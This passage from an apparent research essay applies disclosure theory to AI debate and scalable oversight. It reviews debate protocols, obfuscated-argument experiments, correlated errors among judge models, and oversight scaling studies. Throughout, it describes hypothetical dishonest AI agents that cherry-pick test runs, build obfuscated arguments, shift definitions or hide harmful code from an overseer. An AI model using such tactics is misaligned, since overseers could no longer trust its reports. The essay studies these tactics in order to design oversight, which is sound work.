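Kartik and colleagues get a different result when both agents may hold the same piece of evidence. In that case, with no costs, two opposed agents each disclose strictly less than they would alone, and some decision-makers would prefer having either agent alone to having both.

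In the grades example, suppose each agent independently has an 80% chance of getting the grade. The delegate alone would show a 3, because the manager takes its silence to mean 2.08. With a rival, silence from both might also mean that the rival is hiding a good grade, so she takes it to mean 3, and the delegate no longer gains by showing a 3. The manager still benefits from having both agents in this case, because the rival shows her the 1s and 2s, and her average squared error falls from 0.76 to 0.40.

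### What counts as evidence from an AI agent

An AI agent's report usually mixes evidence with talk. Forecasts and judgments of risk are talk. If the delegate says there is a 2% chance that payments will break, the manager cannot check that today. She can compare its past forecasts with what happened in those releases, but that only helps her judge how far to trust the next one. A summary falls between evidence and talk, because the rival can sometimes point to something in the record that contradicts it.

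Other outputs can be evidence, but each proves less than it may seem to.

| Output | What a check can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The words are in the source | Whether another passage says the opposite |
| Test run on a protected server | The code passed these tests on this run | Whether the tests cover the real risks, and how many earlier runs failed |
| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold and the conclusion is what the manager needs |
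| Log that the agent can't edit | The recorded events happened | Anything that the log doesn't record |

The delegate can also produce misleading evidence without faking anything. Suppose a faulty version passes an unreliable refund test 30% of the time. If the delegate can run the test four times and show only the best result, it can show a pass for the faulty version 76% of the time. The pass is real, but it is weak evidence unless the manager knows how many times the delegate ran the test.

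A server that automatically numbers every run would solve this. If the delegate shows her run 4, she knows that runs 1 to 3 exist and can ask for them, so the unraveling argument applies again. Numbering the runs is probably more useful than asking the delegate for a longer report. The tests need the same protection.

Evidence can also partly replace the commitment that other models rely on, although the manager may still have to fix in advance what she will do when evidence is missing.

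### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave the judge a question about a text that only the debaters could read. In this setting, only quotations from the text count as verifiable evidence.

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text to choose correctly, though extracts selected from the text did. A follow-up experiment that added a round of counterarguments also showed no benefit.

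Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer, interactive debates and verified quotations. Their error analysis fits the theory of disclosure well. They attributed 52% of the errors in consultancies to experts who withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. In debates, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid.

This is roughly what we would expect from Milgrom and Roberts. The judges hadn't read the story, so even if they suspected a consultant of leaving out passages, they couldn't know which ones or what was in them, but an opponent could quote those passages.

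In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked those that matched. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debates and 48% with only the question.

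We can't tell how much of these large gains came from the arguments, because the debates also gave the judge parts of a text that she would otherwise never have seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, included tasks where the judge had the same material as the debaters. Debate still did better than consultancy when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the text was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks the results were mixed.

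It now seems likely that much of the benefit came from opponents quoting text that the judge could not otherwise see, so less of it than first thought may have come from the truth being easier to argue for. To measure what the arguments add, an experiment could give a second group of judges the same quotations without the arguments. Experiments with AI critics in 2026 examine more closely what happens when the critic knows less than the agent it checks.

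The release manager doesn't have time to read all the code, so most of it is effectively hidden from her. A rival that points her to the right 20 lines would help for the same reason a quotation helped these judges. If she has already read the code and can't tell whether it is safe, the hidden-text results give her much less reason to expect a rival to help.

### When a few checks make things worse

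A judge can usually check only a few of the statements in a debate, and checking those few can lead her to a worse verdict than checking none.

Suppose everything the honest debater says is true, and 70% of what the dishonest debater says is also true because he lies only where it matters. A checking tool rejects every false statement, but also 5% of true ones, perhaps because the source doesn't mention some detail in the wording. From the arguments alone, the judge picks the honest debater 90% of the time. If she instead checks one statement, chosen at random from either side, and picks the debater who made it if it passes and the other debater if it fails, she is right only 64% of the time. Most of her mistakes come from confirming a true statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting him about everything else, even though the statement may have little to do with the question.

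A judge who understood the tool wouldn't do this. If she is 90% sure which debater is honest, no single check should change her verdict. Her confidence should fall to 57% if the tool rejects a statement by the debater she trusts, and only to 86% if it confirms a statement by the other debater.

If the debaters' arguments stay the same, a free check can't make a judge less accurate on average as long as she weighs the result correctly, because she could always ignore it. Any drop in her average accuracy must come from her weighing the result wrongly or from the debaters changing their arguments.

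People seem to misread the results of their own checks. *Confirmation bias* reports a study in which participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The debaters' behavior is a problem even for a judge who reasons perfectly. Kartik and colleagues note that when showing evidence is costly, free access to a limited amount of outside information can leave a decision-maker worse off because the expert then discloses less, so she may do better to give up that access in advance. If the judge also tends to reward confirmed statements, a dishonest debater has a reason to fill its case with true but irrelevant ones.

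The judge can avoid some of this by letting each debater choose which of its opponent's statements she checks, instead of choosing at random. An honest debater will pick a false statement that matters, but a dishonest one will look for a true statement that the tool is likely to reject. If the honest debater makes 20 true statements and the tool's errors are independent, the tool has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one. The tool should therefore distinguish statements that the source contradicts from those it doesn't address, and the honest debater needs a chance to reply before the judge decides.

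## Claims too large to check: breaking an argument into parts and cross-examining it

A rival can sometimes tell that a claim is false without being able to show where the error is. The delegate reports that the new version of the payment service is safe, but that conclusion depends on thousands of smaller claims about the code. The manager could check any one of them in a few minutes, but she can't check them all. Debate protocols are meant to solve this by making the two agents narrow their dispute to one small question she can answer.

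### Halving the dispute

Suppose the delegate runs a calculation of a million steps and reports the result. The manager can check a single step but can't redo the whole calculation, so the delegate has to state what the computer's memory held at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the rival picks a half to dispute. The delegate then states what the memory held in the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the manager checks it. A delegate with the right result wins whatever the rival picks, but one with a wrong result loses if the rival always picks a half that contains an error.

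Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to argue for debate. A judge without debaters can handle problems in the class NP, where a proposed solution can be confirmed quickly. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

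Optimal play is a demanding assumption, because the rival has to know which half contains the error. The rival can rerun a million-step calculation to find out. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, it might need more time than any real computer has, so the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems. A debater with a wrong answer could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

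Suppose the delegate uses their recipe to defend the false claim that the new version never loses a refund. It picks a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true, such as "every refund lost in the trial was lost by the old server". It then claims that this statement is true, and that if it is true, the new version never loses a refund. Since the conclusion is false, one of these two claims must be false, but the rival doesn't know which. The delegate can split each claim again in the same way to get four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a random check has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

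Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but a rival that could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. They found the arguments about physics much harder to tell from honest ones.

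The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a correct argument may also have 1,024 steps that all need to be true. A dishonest rival can then claim that the argument contains an error it can't locate. If the judge checks one step at random, it will be correct, but it almost certainly would be in an obfuscated argument too, so the check barely helps her tell the two apart. In the physics debates, honest arguments already had around 30 parts when the debaters had expanded less than half of them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final small question.

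Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or would still be right if a few of its steps were wrong. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may be 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write out a justification that a layperson could check step by step.

### Questioning a copy

Debaters can also escape refutation by changing what they mean. Suppose the delegate says the trial included all active customers, and that active customers make 99% of payments. If the rival disputes the first statement, the delegate defines "active" customers as those who paid during the trial. If the rival disputes the second, the delegate defines them as anyone with an open account. Each statement is true under its own definition, but together they don't show that the customers in the trial make 99%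 of payments.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 that introduced cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment, which the opponent can later question and quote to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The delegate therefore has to settle on one meaning from the start or risk contradicting itself. Saving a copy is easy with a language model. For the human debaters, Barnes and Christiano had to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

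If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. But it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a copy of the delegate can't locate the error either. For debaters with realistic computing power, Barnes and Christiano hope only to reach a smaller class, MA, which is roughly the questions for which the debater can write out a complete proof that a checker can verify quickly.

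### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and show that the judge then has little to do. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes, and that the number of answers needed from humans doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

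In the simplest version, every human would give the same answer to each small question. The delegate writes out all its steps, the rival points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the delegate's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and the rival can find it by checking them all.

Real human judgments vary, so the full protocol works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear flaw. When the delegate reaches a particular study, the round goes as follows:

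1. The delegate estimates how likely a person is to say that the study is clearly flawed, for example 75%.
2. Each agent asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the delegate continues as if a person had called the study flawed, and leaves it out. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the result is 0.5 and the study goes. Neither agent can steer the outcome as long as the other's number is random.
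3. The rival either accepts the estimate, in which case the delegate goes on to the next step, or challenges it, which ends the debate.
4. After a challenge, human raters answer the question about that study. If the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, the delegate wins. Otherwise the rival wins.

If the rival never challenges, the delegate's final answer stands. A correct claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, whatever the dishonest side does and however much computing power it has. To get the right verdict 99% of the time, the manager would have to run about 130 debates and accept the majority verdict.

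The fixed number of human answers can be very large. It depends on how much small errors in the individual answers can change the final one, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number K. With K = 1, if no individual probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than one point. Even then, the figures in the proof require estimates accurate to about 1/600, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle a single challenge. A practical version would presumably use a much looser standard. If K is larger, the number of answers grows with its square, so the method saves nothing once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps. (This tolerance for small errors is also what a debater with other aims exploits in the model by Holland and colleagues.)

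These human answers are needed only during training. After that, the manager accepts the delegate's answer unless the rival objects.

The main drawback is that the delegate must write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. For the payment service, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce even when its own reasoning is short. The agents would then have to explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of errors that neither can find.

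### Betting on where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have the delegate, called the prover, break its claim into parts. The rival, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the error. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimator is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. In the last round, a person judges whether the part in dispute is true. If the estimator said 90% and the prover said that was too low, the prover gains 0.1 if the person says yes and loses 0.9 if the person says no.

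Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and neither agent knows which part is false. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each part is then 90% likely to be true, yet the whole claim is certainly false. The prover gains little from these estimates, because whichever part it picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

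The estimator also has to be consistent. If it gives the whole claim a 20% probability but its probabilities for the parts imply 80%, the prover can point this out and gain from the difference. The stakes rise every round, so a prover that tells the truth throughout eventually gains more than it lost earlier.

This protection against obfuscation has a drawback. A dishonest estimator can say the same things about ten parts that are all true, and the honest prover then also gains very little. To win reliably, the prover needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The protocol may reject a true claim that has no stable argument, but an honest estimator can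 still beat a false claim. This kind of failure is probably better for the release manager, since she would delay some safe versions instead of releasing unsafe ones.

An earlier version of the paper defined this stability condition in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator could still fail on a rare kind. It assumes that the prover's strategy is fixed first and the estimator is then fitted to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The proof shows that an estimator of limited size exists for each prover, but the procedure it uses to build one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The size limit also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts at each level. That factor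 is about a billion for ten parts, so the theorem is useful only when the prover breaks each claim into very few parts.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 covers the same kind of problem and is easier to follow. The agents agree in advance on a rule for how the parts determine the whole, such as a majority vote. The debate then goes like this:

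1. The delegate breaks its claim into parts and says which of them are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must support the claim.
2. The rival works out how sensitive the claim is to errors in the parts. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, the delegate loses at once.
3. Otherwise the rival picks one part at random, and the delegate has to break that part down in the same way.
4. At the bottom, a person answers one small question. The delegate wins if its answer matches the person's.

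Suppose the claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the delegate says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is in fact false, at most half of the papers support it, so the delegate must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If the rival picks a paper at random from the two thirds, the chance that it is one of these is at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

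The sensitivity of this claim is 4, the inverse of that chance. If the delegate instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn the majority. A random check would find that paper only one time in 50, so the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of 4, the delegate loses without any check, even if all 50 papers are sound.

For other rules, the rival gives each part a nonnegative weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, which Li and colleagues call fractional block sensitivity, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the rival uses the weights with this sum and picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, its chance of finding a false part in a false claim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. If a claim requires all of its n parts to be true,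 the sensitivity is n. If it rests on three parts and any two are enough, the sensitivity is 1.5, because a false claim then has at least two false parts.

If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64. The chance that n runs all miss it is then at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 293. If every claim has 99 parts, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 end points. A rival with enough computing power could go through them all and send the manager a single error, as in doubly-efficient debate, but 293 random runs need far less work. With ten levels, though, the same calculation gives almost five million runs.

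The rival only has to understand how the argument fits together well enough to pick the parts with the right probabilities, even if it doesn't know which papers are unsound. When the argument is robust enough, a rival may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that use a single AI system. Li and colleagues explain that one version works when the calculation can tolerate errors in a small fraction of the human answers. That version needs the whole calculation to be specified at the start, whereas in a debate the delegate can break its claims down as it goes.

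### What each protocol promises

| Protocol | What the delegate must provide | Where the guarantee holds | When honesty is the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The whole argument, written out in checkable steps | Every question | Whatever the opponent does |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument with few parts at each level | On average over questions | When the estimator is fitted to a known prover |
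| Li and colleagues' protocol | An argument with low sensitivity at each level | Every question | Whatever the opponent does |

The difference in the last column matters for training. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, and an agent can learn it even while its opponent is still changing. Li and colleagues say that training towards such strategies is much more stable than training one agent to respond to another's fixed strategy. A guarantee for every question also suits the release manager better, since she is dealing with one particular report.

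In economic terms, these protocols let a person verify the delegate's claim that the version is safe, which would otherwise be cheap talk. The rules turn the claim into a series of commitments that a person can test at one randomly chosen or disputed point. All three protocols assume, but don't ensure, that the human answer to each small question is right, or at least that the average answer is. If a person wrongly contradicted the delegate in only 1% of runs, an honest delegate would have a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs.

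### Can a better protocol avoid the limit?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for one answer at a time. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the rival and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers to be right with probability at least 1 − ε. In the example, 99% reliability requires at least 63 answers, and the protocol uses 293. The count includes answers that the rival predicts for itself, so the rival can't avoid the limit by checking privately.

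The proof shows that for any way of choosing questions, some set of errors would overturn the claim and probably go undetected. So when a claim rests on 50 papers out of 99, cleverer cross-examination doesn't help if the rival has no information about where the errors might be.

A rival that has some idea where the error is might do better. A coding agent that has seen thousands of refund bugs may know which function to suspect, and the proof doesn't cover such knowledge. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make systematic use of the rival's abilities. Another way around the limit would be to know something about how human judgments are produced, as if one could read the judge's code, but they consider this implausible.

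### Which tasks have stable arguments

Stable arguments are most likely where many separate pieces of evidence bear on the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest empirical science and legal arguments as examples. Their main example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, where a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be badly flawed without changing the majority. However, the protocol only tests whether most studies support the drug. The agents and the judge have to accept beforehand that a majority of studies is a good guide to whether the drug works.

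In most mathematical proofs, one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate only for less precise claims.

Software probably falls in between. If the new version is safe only when all 200 of its modules work, the sensitivity is 200, and testing each module more thoroughly doesn't change that. The delegate would need a different argument, such as the results of 30 broad tests, most of which would fail if there were a serious fault anywhere. To hide such a fault, the delegate would have to misreport many results, and the rival could probably catch it by rerunning a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think code review should work in much the same way in prover-estimator debate. The reviewer can keep asking for tests until the evidence no longer depends on any single one,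 and doesn't have to find the bug.

Claims about typical performance are easier to support than claims that nothing will go wrong. Suppose the manager needs at least 95% of payments to go through, and the delegate says that 99% did in the trial. If the true share was below 95%, more than 4% of the payments must have failed without the delegate admitting it, so the sensitivity is about 25. That is much more manageable than the sensitivity of a claim that no payment failed. But an attacker may need a security flaw in only one place, so stable arguments may be hardest to find for some of the risks that worry the manager most.

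The delegate needs only one stable argument, and training would reward it for finding one. But it may know that the version is safe and have only fragile arguments for that conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often this happens, and the long chains of reasoning in the physics debates suggest it could be common.

### Would agents learn to debate well?

A protocol in which honesty wins is of little use if the agents don't learn to play it honestly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, a proposer answers a series of questions and argues for its answers, a responder argues against them, and a judge decides each round. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, and nobody tells them the right answers.

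One difficulty is scoring the responder, which loses every round against a perfect proposer no matter what it says. If we judge responders by how many rounds they lose in the worst case, they all look equally good, including one that never raises a useful objection. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the proposer has a 25% chance of starting with a wrong answer and a bad argument. If the responder goes along with this, the proposer wins with that answer and repeats it forever. If the responder instead loses credit only in rounds it could have won, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. A developer would find this scoring rule hard to copy exactly, because she usually doesn't know which debates the rival could have won.

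Even with better scoring, opposed debaters can give many wrong answers. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to almost every question from the start, but the argument that will convince the judge changes unpredictably from one question to the next. A proposer that answers truthfully can still lose half its rounds, so a proposer that gives many wrong answers can have an equally good worst-case score. Opposed debaters may therefore be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

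Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore training with cooperating agents. These examples are artificial, built to show what can go wrong, and we can't tell from them how often it would happen with language models. Li and colleagues cite the more encouraging case of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical reasoning model from 2025, whose developers used a similar process in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Cooperation also works in the theory only because both debaters want the right answer, and if the manager could rely on that, she would have much less need for a rival.

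## A rival that knows less than the delegate

In most of the models above, both agents see the same state. A real rival would know less, like a reviewer who gets the finished code two days late. It might read the logs slightly differently from the delegate or miss a fault altogether.

### Honest reports that differ

Suppose first that the errors are small. Two agents both want too wide a release, and the manager acts on the lower of their separate reports. Each agent's estimate of θ is now 0.05 too high or too low, with equal chance, and every value of θ was equally likely beforehand.

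The delegate, with a bias of 0.1, sees 0.5 and considers reporting 0.6. There is a 25% chance that the other agent saw 0.6. In that case θ must be 0.55, so the delegate wants 0.65. An honest report would keep the release at 0.5, while the exaggerated one would raise it to 0.6. Otherwise the other agent saw 0.5 or less, and the exaggeration changes nothing. Exaggerating therefore never hurts the delegate and sometimes helps it. The other agent has the same incentive, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

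Battaglini showed that threats meant to deter disagreement also fail, because honest agents now sometimes disagree. If each agent sees the true state 95% of the time and a random number otherwise, they disagree in about 10% of cases, so the manager can no longer respond to disagreement by believing that θ is 0.

In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) get around this by asking each agent for only part of the answer. For example, the manager could divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 cells, in ten blocks of ten. The delegate reports the cell's position within its block. The rival reports the cell's position plus the block's number minus 1, starting again from 1 after 10. If θ is 0.525, it lies in the third cell of the sixth block, so the delegate says 3 and the rival says 8. Neither number is much use alone, but together they identify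 the cell, and the manager picks its midpoint.

If the delegate says 4 instead, the two numbers point to 0.435, and if it says 2, they point to 0.615. A delegate with a bias of 0.02 wants 0.545, so it does best by telling the truth. With this numbering, any lie by one agent moves the action by at least nine cells, much further than either agent wants. Every pair of numbers points to some cell, so the manager never has to interpret a contradiction.

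Honesty is strictly better for both agents here, so it remains better if they make mistakes rarely enough. Ambrus and Lu prove that the principal can get as close to full revelation as she likes if the range of possible states is large enough compared with the biases. The payment service may not meet that requirement. On a scale from 0 to 1, this arrangement would fail with any number of cells if both agents had a bias of 0.1. The manager also gets no warning when an agent is mistaken, because the wrong number still corresponds to a cell, possibly one far from the truth.

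Frequent small errors are harder to deal with than rare large ones. If θ is 0.53, the delegate may see 0.529 and say 3, while the rival sees 0.531 and says 9. The manager then picks 0.625. Agents near a boundary have reason to second-guess each other, and honest reporting can unravel from there. Ambrus and Lu don't know in general how much a single round of reports can convey in this case, but they offer two remedies:

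- The delegate first announces where the cell boundaries lie. It chooses them so that the rival's estimate is certain to fall in the same cell as its own, and then both agents report their numbers. This works only for some kinds of error, and it still needs a large range of states.
- Both agents report privately to an impartial mediator, which could be a simple program. The mediator passes on compatible reports, and replaces incompatible ones with a pair built around a random number. That number can be so extreme that a liar's expected loss is infinite, which requires an unlimited range of states.

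Battaglini (2004) studied imperfectly informed experts when the state has several dimensions. According to Ambrus and Lu, full revelation is possible in a specific model where the range of states is unlimited and the principal starts with no idea which states are more likely. The result does not extend to a principal with ordinary prior beliefs, such as a manager who knows that most versions are nearly ready.

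If the manager could commit to a rule, she could threaten to pick one end of the scale at random whenever the reports differ. Ambrus and Lu note that this threat can keep agents honest despite rare mistakes. But if each agent is right 95% of the time, their honest reports would still differ in about a tenth of cases, and she would have to carry out the threat each time.

### Faults that every rival misses

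A rival reviewing code may fail to notice a fault at all, unlike an agent that looks at the right thing but measures it with a small error. The obvious remedy is to use more rivals.

Suppose three rivals each find a given serious fault 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If they always miss the same faults, the chance is 0.3, and the manager gains nothing from the second and third rivals. If all three succeed or fail together 39% of the time and are independent otherwise, the chance is about 0.13, nearly five times the chance with independent rivals.

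I chose 39% because it matches a recent measurement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another. Each question had also been answered by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

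Some of these questions were ambiguous, so a model's "error" may be a minority opinion. But on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) used a task closer to the rivals' own. Three small models each had to spot false claims, which the researchers made by changing a number or a name in a true statement. All three models accepted the same altered number 15.9% of the time, about three times as often as expected if their errors were independent. For altered names the rate was only 3.1%, but that was 18 times the expected rate. These figures exclude claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, also failed to catch, so they don't come only from claims that were too hard for any model.

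Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate outside model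 as 67% correct.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. This result still suggests a reason to prefer debate to voting, since a lone dissenter who would be outvoted might win an argument if it can show its evidence.

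Evidence was the remedy that worked best in these studies. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted source for each claim, the models never all accepted the same altered number or name. But the source helped only with errors it addressed. The panel's majority accepted about 14% of self-contradictory claims when it had a source and about 1% when it had none, presumably because the models checked the claims against the source and overlooked the contradictions. For the release manager, having rivals with different logs and test tools may therefore matter more than having rivals from different developers.

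If she measures the 70% by planting faults in old versions and counting how many the rival finds, she will probably overestimate it. The accidental faults left in a real report are ones the delegate missed, and a similar model is likely to miss them too.

### When a critic's knowledge is useful

Even if the rival finds the fault, the manager has to recognize that the rival is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when that happens. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debates, a critic based on the same strong model then agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer,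 so the critic couldn't help only by quoting text the judge hadn't seen.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see whether judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

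| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

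With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before, which is the improvement a release manager would want most.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the problem and the answer, and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges often only summarized what the critic had said. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage did not predict the results.

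In the successful pairings, judges that heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, so they could have done about as well by adopting its verdict without checking. It would be dangerous to conclude that judges can skip checking, because nobody had given these critics a reason to mislead. The experiment shows how much an honest, knowledgeable critic can help, but it doesn't test whether judges could catch one that argued for a wrong answer in order to win.

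Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges that read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges that read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the chance of a rebuttal deters agents that want to lie. The agents in this experiment had no motive to lie, so the result doesn't contradict the model. Later speeches may also be useful in training, which the experiment didn't cover.

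Five pairings are too few to be conclusive. The two requirements failed together both times, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. The three pairings where debate helped were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. But the manager can easily repeat the test with old versions whose outcomes she knows. She can judge each from the delegate's work alone and see whether the rival does better. If it doesn't, she has little reason to pay for its objections.

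### As the delegate gets stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured general ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In their debates, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model judged.

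Curves fitted to the results give debate an estimated success rate of 51.7% when the system being overseen is 400 points ahead of the overseer, even if the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. A judge that flipped a coin would succeed 50% of the time, and the estimate falls towards that figure as the gap widens. The estimates for the other three oversight games are lower, from 9.4% to 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games, so the comparison overstates debate's advantage.

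More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on three of the four sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no more persuasive than weaker ones. A judge that keeps up with the debaters may therefore be enough. But each set had only 20 questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before. A newer model trained on winning debates might be much more persuasive.

One of the other games is closer to the release manager's problem. A model hid a harmful function in a working program, and an overseer inspected the code. Stronger models more often produced a hidden function that worked, but their working functions were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. Engels and colleagues caution that these hidden functions were simpler than real attacks.

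### When the delegate acts

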